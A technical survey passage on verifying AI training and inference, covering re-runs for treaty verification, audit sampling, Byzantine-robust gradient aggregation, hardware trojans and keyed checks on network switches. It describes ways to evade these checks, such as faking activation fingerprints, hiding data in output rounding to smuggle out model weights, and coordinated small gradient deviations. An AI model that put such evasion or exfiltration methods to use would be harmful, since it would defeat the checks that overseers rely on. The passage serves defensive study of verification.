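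Activation fingerprints are even less suited to this threat. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a server could write any text it liked, run the correct model on that text and submit perfect fingerprints. A provider couldn't save money this way by using a smaller model, because producing the fingerprints takes the full model. But a trojan that alters only the final choice of token leaves the full model running, so its text would pass. Activation-DiFR also shares its random matrix with the server, so someone who controls the chip can alter the activations in any direction that the matrix reduces to zero. With 4,096 activations reduced to 32 numbers, there are at least 4,064 such independent directions.

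### Re-running work for an outside verifier

Re-running may also help governments check each other. Suppose two states agree to limit the training of powerful AI models, and one (the Verifier) wants to know whether the other (the Prover) has described its data centres' work truthfully. Baker and colleagues propose repeating random parts of that work. For training, the Verifier picks pairs of successive saved checkpoints and repeats the steps between them. For inference, it re-runs a sample of prompts.

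Neither side would trust the other's machines, so the re-runs would happen in a small trusted cluster. The Verifier would supply, guard and operate the chips. The Prover would supervise their use and control what information leaves the building, so that the Verifier can't take the Prover's models or data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order".

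A GPU of the same type as the Prover's may contain the same trojan, so Baker and colleagues suggest having the Prover convert its code to run on the Verifier's hardware, or comparing chips from different suppliers, which would expose uncoordinated trojans. Emulating the Prover's chips in software is practical only at a very small scale, because one expert they interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

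Baker and colleagues also describe how a Prover could cheat by joining records from two different training runs and presenting them as one. Like a trojan that fires once, this leaves every step correct except the one at the join. If the record has 1,000 segments and the Verifier repeats ten, it has a 1 percent chance of finding the join. They therefore recommend adding tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

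*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design that stops the Prover from changing its records later. A device on the data centre's outside connections hashes everything that enters or leaves. The Verifier keeps the hashes and the Prover keeps the data. The Verifier can later pick any hash, and the Prover must then send the matching data to a separate cluster that the Verifier trusts, which repeats the work. Passive optical splitters copy the signals between the parts of the device, so each side can check the other's processors without having to trust them.

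The Verifier decides how often to issue these challenges. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random challenges find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 challenges would find at least one with 96 percent probability, however many records there are. In their upper estimate, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs produces 6.3 × 10^15 hashes a year, one for every token. If only one of those hashes were false, the chance that 3,200 challenges would include it is about one in two trillion.

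The design doesn't specify how to replay the work. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using either identical hardware that the Verifier doesn't trust, with network taps controlling what goes in and out, or software emulation.

Tolerance for rounding also lets the Prover hide data in its output, about 0.1 bits per token without failing a replay, as Cankaya and colleagues estimate. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs generating 2,000 tokens per second each could send out 40 megabits of hidden data per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would close this channel, which is one reason to record batch sizes, software versions and seeds along with the text.

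### How to spend a checking budget

Random sampling is only one way to use a limited number of re-runs. Suppose that a service produces a million answers a day and can afford to re-run 10,000 of them. It could choose them at random. It could re-run every answer to a high-stakes request, say 1,000 a day, and spread the remaining 9,000 re-runs over everything else. Or it could run a cheap automatic test on every answer and re-run the ones that look suspicious. The table assumes that this test flags 1 percent of all answers, including half of those with accidental errors, and that an attacker who knows the test can avoid it:

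| Errors in a day | Uniform sample | High-stakes answers in full, then a sample | Suspicious answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accidental error in a random answer | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| One deliberate error in a high-stakes answer | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| One deliberate error in an ordinary answer | 1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 300 deliberate errors in ordinary answers | 95% | 93% | 0% |

If few answers are high-stakes, a service can check all of them in full and still have almost as much computing capacity left to check the rest. It can also hold back each high-stakes answer until a second chip has confirmed it, whereas an audit the next day could find an error only after it had done damage. But somebody has to decide which answers are high-stakes, and a few lines of code in reply to a routine question may end up in a bank's payment system. In training, it is harder to pick out a small high-stakes part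 because one corrupted step can alter weights that the model uses for every later answer.

Re-running only the computations that look suspicious is the most efficient way to find accidental faults. When Google trained Gemini 2.5, it repeated only the 0.25 percent of steps flagged as suspicious. A random sample of the same size would have caught only about one in 400 of the corruptions that those repeats confirmed. But a trojan that produces plausible results never triggers a re-run, so at least a small random sample of the normal-looking results must be re-run too.

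After confirming a mismatch, the operator can increase the re-run budget to cover everything in the log that the same chip produced, and then search the other chips' logs for inputs like the one that caused the mismatch. If the operator kept the inputs and outputs, this could expose earlier uses of the same trigger that random sampling missed.

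## Training when some workers send false gradients

Re-running a sample of the work finds errors after they have happened. In data-parallel training, the operator can also limit the damage beforehand, because each step combines gradients from many replicas and the combining rule can discount values that look abnormal. A Byzantine worker is a participant that may send arbitrary false values, possibly in coordination with others, such as a defective machine, a tampered one or a dishonest volunteer.

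### Why an average fails

Suppose five workers compute the gradient for one weight. Four get 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and the fifth sends −50. The mean is −9.2, so the update moves the weight in the wrong direction and about nine times too far. The median, or middle value, is 1.0.

If four workers send numbers that add up to 4, a fifth can set the mean to any number U by sending 5U − 4. Sending −19, for example, makes the mean −3. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single false worker who knows the other gradients can make any weighted sum with fixed, nonzero weights equal any vector it chooses. Adding more workers doesn't help, because the false worker can send a larger gradient.

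### Rules that limit one worker's influence

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two simple replacements for the mean of the workers' gradients. The coordinate-wise median takes the median separately for each weight. The trimmed mean drops the k largest and k smallest values for each weight and averages the rest.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole gradients. With n workers, of which up to f may be false, it gives each gradient a score:

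s(i) = sum of ‖g_i − g_j‖² over the n − f − 2 gradients closest to g_i

Krum uses the gradient with the lowest score and discards the others. The score excludes distant gradients because two false workers could otherwise cooperate. One would send a vector far enough away to drag the average of all the vectors with it, and the other would send that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance to the rest. MultiKrum averages the m gradients with the lowest scores, so it discards less of the honest workers' computation.

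Centered clipping, from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, starts from a guess v, such as the previous step's result, and moves it repeatedly:

v ← v + (1/n) · sum of (g_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖g_i − v‖)

No worker can move v by more than τ/n in one pass. In the example, with a starting guess of 1.0 and τ = 0.2, the first pass gives 0.96 and further passes settle at 0.95.

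| Rule | Result in the example | False workers it tolerates out of n |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −9.2 | None |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | Fewer than n/2 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 0.97 | Up to k, with k below n/2 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 1.0 | Fewer than (n − 2)/2 |
| MultiKrum, f = 1, m = 4 | 1.0 | Fewer than n/2 |
| Centered clipping, τ = 0.2 | 0.95 | Fewer than n/3 under the bound used below |

### How far off the result can be

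A rule that tolerates false workers only limits how far they can move the result. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure the remaining error with a robustness coefficient κ, the largest possible ratio of the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest workers' average to the variance of the honest gradients.

No rule can bring κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose that n = 100 and f = 10, and that 90 workers send 0 and ten send 1. A robust rule must return 0, because the 90 may be the honest workers and they all agree. But the ten that sent 1 may instead be honest, and ten of those that sent 0 may be false. The honest average is then 10/90 = 0.111 and the variance is 0.0988, so κ is at least 0.111²/0.0988 = 0.125, which equals 10/(100 − 20).

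Practitioners had preferred MultiKrum to Krum for years, although nobody had proved that it was robust. Bareilles and colleagues supplied the first proof. Their upper bound for MultiKrum is never worse than their bound for Krum, and when false workers are rare it becomes better once MultiKrum averages more than about 17 percent of the gradients. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, list bounds for other rules. With 100 workers, ten of them false, the formulas give:

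| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.125 | |
| Centered clipping | 0.125 | 0.29 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 | 1.3 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 90 gradients | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 |

A κ above 1 means that, in the worst case, the result is further from the honest average than a typical honest gradient is. This can happen with Krum because it returns a single worker's gradient and loses the benefit of averaging.

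Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If each worker has b training examples and a fraction α of the workers is false, Yin and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee an error in the learned weights below the order of

(1/√b) · (α + 1/√n)

even on well-behaved (strongly convex) problems. With 100 workers, ten of them false, both terms in the brackets are 0.1, so the false workers roughly double the error that comes from having limited data.

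These bounds assume that the honest workers draw their data from the same source. When their data differ, an honest worker with unusual data looks like one sending false gradients. Gaucher and colleagues put the largest tolerable share of workers sending false gradients at 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how fast the differences between honest gradients grow with the gradient itself. Differences in data matter much less in a data centre, where the operator can shuffle the data, than in training shared among volunteers or hospitals.

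Robust rules can also harm training when no worker sends false gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26, where a median-based rule returns 1.26 rather than the mean, however many workers there are. In their test on handwritten digits, half the images belonged to one class and a quarter to another, and models trained with the median or Krum learned only those two classes. They consider these rules adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, but warn against them for language tasks, where gradients often have extreme values.

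### Small deviations that add up

False workers who know the rule don't need to send −50. Like the small deliberate bias that escapes loss monitors, their gradients can stay within the normal spread and all lean the same way. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this defeats every rule that treats each step separately, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. If a fraction δ of the workers is false, there are problems on which the final loss stays above its minimum by at least the order of

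δσ²/μ

however long training continues. Here σ² is the variance of the honest gradients and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The flatter the loss, the greater the possible damage.

Their remedy is to have each worker send a running average of its own gradients, called worker momentum. If each new gradient gets a weight of 0.1 in the average, random noise shrinks to about 23 percent of its original size while a consistent bias keeps its full size, so the bias a false worker can hide in the noise is less than a quarter as large. Combined with a robust rule, this provably converges if the same workers are false throughout training. If the false workers can change from step to step, the lower bound applies to every algorithm.

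Large models have a further problem, because small shifts in every coordinate add up to a large total error. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the median and the trimmed mean can have an error of order σ√(εd), where ε is the fraction of workers sending false gradients, d is the number of weights and σ² is here the largest variance in any single direction. The best possible error is of order σ√ε, which is smaller by a factor of √d, or about 265,000 for 70 billion weights. The larger error is a worst case that assumes nothing about the gradients beyond that variance.

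Stronger rules reach σ√ε by finding directions in which the gradients vary unusually widely and removing the outliers there. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026), in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, note that finding the largest variance over all the weights of a language model takes too much computation. They consider RandEigen, which works on random low-dimensional projections, the best practical version. In their experiments, even this rule let small, consistent signals through. Data owners adjusted their updates to resemble ordinary ones, and the finished model still carried a statistical trace of their text.

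### BTARD: clipping, hashes and random validators

Most robust rules assume a trusted server that receives every gradient. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed BTARD (Byzantine-tolerant all-reduce) for volunteers who train a model together without one. Everyone has the training data, and a public random seed determines each worker's batch, so any worker can recompute another's gradient. One step works as follows:

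1. Each worker cuts its gradient into n slices and publishes a hash of each slice.
2. Worker j collects slice j from everyone, combines the slices by centered clipping, publishes a hash of the result, and sends the result to all.
3. The workers jointly generate a random number that none of them can predict or control.
4. This number selects validators, who each recompute one other worker's gradient instead of computing their own for the next step.
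5. If a validator reports a mismatch with the published hashes, everyone recomputes that gradient. The group bans the worker who sent a false gradient, or the validator if the accusation was false.

Clipping limits the damage an attacker can do in any one step, and the validators limit how many steps it can attack before the group bans it.

Worker j could also falsify the combined gradient in step 2. The other workers can't repeat this step without receiving every gradient, so they test it with a random vector. Once centered clipping has converged, the clipped differences add up to zero. In the five-worker example they are 0.05, 0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and −0.2. Each worker publishes the dot product of its clipped difference with a random vector z, and these numbers must also add up to zero. The group draws z only after worker j has published its hash, just as Freivalds' check draws its random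 vector after the answer is given.

Gorbunov and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on small images with 16 workers, seven of them malicious. Without attacks, final accuracy was between 0.6 points below and 0.1 above that of ordinary training. With two validators, which used an eighth of the computing power, the model recovered from every attack they tried, while the median and the other defences failed against most of them. One validator was enough except against the attack that used the smallest coordinated deviations. The workers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps.

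They also trained ALBERT-large, a small language model, with seven malicious workers out of 16 and with 31 out of 64. The model recovered here too, and clipping took less than 4 percent of each step's time. They did not test the language model against attacks that use small coordinated deviations, which are harder to run on many machines.

BTARD would catch a defective GPU as readily as a dishonest volunteer if training is bitwise deterministic. A worker that cheats only once would usually go undetected, as it would with a single shadow replica, and only the clipping would limit the harm.

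### SENTINEL: checking what passes between layers

In pipeline-parallel training, workers that hold different layers pass activations forward and derivatives back. These signals are not averaged, so a robust averaging rule has nothing to work on. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Sentinel*, place trusted verifiers between the stages of the pipeline instead. Several workers run copies of each stage on different data, and the verifier keeps a running average M of the activations h that they send:

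M_new = 0.9 · M_old + 0.1 · (average of h over the stage's workers)

The verifier keeps a similar running average for the derivatives. It compares each new signal with the running average in four ways, including the average difference and the share of entries whose sign has changed. It flags a signal outside the usual range, and bans a worker after five flags or one extreme deviation. When a verifier flags a worker, it warns the later verifiers so they don't blame honest workers for processing corrupted input.

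In the main tests, 128 workers trained a language model with 600 million parameters for 5,000 steps. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious, and a quarter of the malicious workers attacked at any one time. Without an attack, the loss was 3.82.

| False signal | Malicious workers caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
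| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Derivatives from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Derivatives with every sign reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Derivatives with 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do little harm, and the most damaging attacks were the easiest to catch. But the loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 in the last row corresponds to about 19 percent higher perplexity, which is substantial damage.

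When three of every eight workers sent mixed attacks, SENTINEL caught 87 to 92 percent of the malicious workers and kept the loss within 0.02 of normal. However, 8 to 18 percent of the workers it banned were honest. On a 4-billion-parameter model with 176 workers, it caught 69 percent of the malicious workers, and the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67. Comparing every worker with a duplicate would catch all the attacks but halve the speed of training.

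SENTINEL needs an honest majority at every stage and only honest workers for about the first 1,000 steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that assigning workers at random gives an honest majority with high probability, but the guarantee is weak for small groups. With 16 stages, 16 workers per stage and 99 percent confidence, their formula allows only five malicious workers out of 256. With eight workers per stage, as in the main tests, it allows none. They also state that SENTINEL does not address backdoors, the kind of attack best suited to small, consistent deviations.

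### An honest majority of identical chips

Accidental defects easily leave an honest majority, meaning that most replicas send correct gradients in any given step. If one GPU in a thousand is defective, a replica made of 2,000 GPUs has an 86 percent chance of containing at least one defective GPU. But these GPUs err so rarely that two replicas would seldom be wrong in the same step, and their errors wouldn't be coordinated.

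A trojan in a chip design can affect every worker, because all the chips in a cluster often share one design. If a date triggers it, all replicas send false gradients at once, so the median is false too. If a pattern in the data triggers it, only the replicas whose batches contain the pattern send false gradients. A robust aggregation rule can then still help, unless the attacker has put the pattern into a large part of the training data.

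Mixing makes of chip reduces this common-mode risk, but two makes are not enough, because one of them always supplies at least half the workers. If three makes supply equal shares and one is compromised, the median still has an honest majority, but the share of compromised workers reaches the one-third limit in the bound for centered clipping. Rounding differences between makes do not matter here, because they are tiny compared with the differences between honest gradients.

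### The cost compared with all-reduce

Large training runs add up gradients by all-reduce, in which the workers pass partial sums to one another until everyone has the total. No machine ever collects the individual gradients that a robust rule needs. For a model with 70 billion weights in bfloat16, one gradient is 140 gigabytes. With 1,000 workers, one step requires:

| Method | Data received by each worker | Data received by the busiest machine |
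|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | 280 GB | 280 GB |
| Robust rule on a central server | 140 GB | 140 TB |
| Every worker collects all gradients | 140 TB | 140 TB |
| Robust rule on slices, as in BTARD | 280 GB | 280 GB |

In practice, each worker is a replica made up of many GPUs that share its load, but the ratios stay the same. Slicing the gradient removes the extra traffic in principle, and BTARD adds only a few published numbers per pair of workers.

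In a data centre, workers that share fast local links often add up their gradients first and send only the total over the slower network. A robust rule that needs every gradient separately would lose this saving, and with groups of eight it would put eight times as much traffic on the slow links. The operator could instead average within each group and take the median across groups, but one false worker can then corrupt its whole group's average. With 1,000 workers in 125 groups, 63 false workers in different groups can control the median, compared with about 500 if every worker counts separately.

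### Network cards and switches

A tampered network card or switch might also corrupt gradients sent between honest chips, altering a different small part of each worker's gradient. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that Krum, or any other rule that returns one worker's vector, can't withstand this, because every vector it could return is partly corrupted. The coordinate-wise median can still work, because only a few workers' values are wrong for any one weight.

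Encryption with an authentication tag stops tampering between two endpoints. The sending GPU must encrypt and tag the data itself, since a network card that has been tampered with could alter the data before encrypting them.

This protection ends at a switch that adds up gradients, as some in data centres do to reduce traffic. The switch has to read the numbers it adds, and no worker has signed the sum it sends on. Even honest switches can go wrong when they run application programs. *Argo* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports ten bugs in five such systems, all caused by interactions between switches or between switches and servers. In one, a counter that reached its maximum and restarted at zero made later switches ignore new data.

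Replica hashes expose a switch that sends different totals to different workers, but not one that sends everyone the same wrong total.

### A keyed check on the sum

The workers can check the total without giving up the switch's help. The following check applies Freivalds' idea to addition, and BTARD's test with the random vector z is a close relative. Let G be the total that the switch returns, and let r be a random vector that the workers know and the switch does not. Before sending its gradient, each worker computes a tag t_i = r·g_i, a single number. If G is the true sum, then

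r·G = r·(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n) = t_1 + t_2 + … + t_n

For example, let two gradients be (1, 2) and (3, −1), and let r = (5, 3). The tags are 11 and 12. The correct total (4, 1) gives 20 + 3 = 23, which equals the sum of the tags. If the switch returns (4, 2), the result is 26 and the check fails. If the arithmetic is on integers modulo a prime p and r is uniformly random, any error that the switch chooses without knowing r passes with probability 1/p.

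The GPUs at both ends must hold r, and the switches and network cards must not. Nobody needs to transmit it, because each GPU can generate r from a short shared key and the step number. The tags must be encrypted too. A switch that knows two gradients and their tags can compute

E = t_1·g_2 − t_2·g_1

and r·E = t_1·t_2 − t_2·t_1 = 0, so it could add E to the total undetected. In the example E is (21, −35), and 5·21 − 3·35 is indeed zero. The tags therefore need to travel over encrypted links that end at the GPUs, and r should change at every step.

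One tampered GPU could leak r to the switch. To prevent this, the workers can draw r jointly, as in BTARD, after each has published a hash of the total it received. This way r no longer has to be secret, but the workers need an extra round of messages. Either way, the check proves only that the switch correctly added the numbers it was given. A tampered GPU can send a false gradient with a matching tag, so the operator still needs some other check on each gradient.

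The equality is exact only if the switch adds integers. With 1,000 workers and 32-bit integers, each value must stay within about ±2 million to keep the total from overflowing, and the traffic is twice that of bfloat16. Choosing one scale for gradients of very different sizes is also hard.

With floating-point numbers, the check needs a tolerance because rounding errors combine as they do in Freivalds' check with a normally distributed vector. For 70 billion bfloat16 entries of similar size, the combined error is roughly 500 times the size of a typical entry. A switch could therefore change one weight's gradient by several hundred times its normal value and still pass the check.

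The workers can avoid this by checking the total in blocks. For blocks of a million entries, the same calculation gives about twice a typical entry, and each worker needs 70,000 tags, or 280 kilobytes in float32. If every worker collects the tags of all 1,000 workers, it receives 280 megabytes, about 0.1 percent of the all-reduce traffic.
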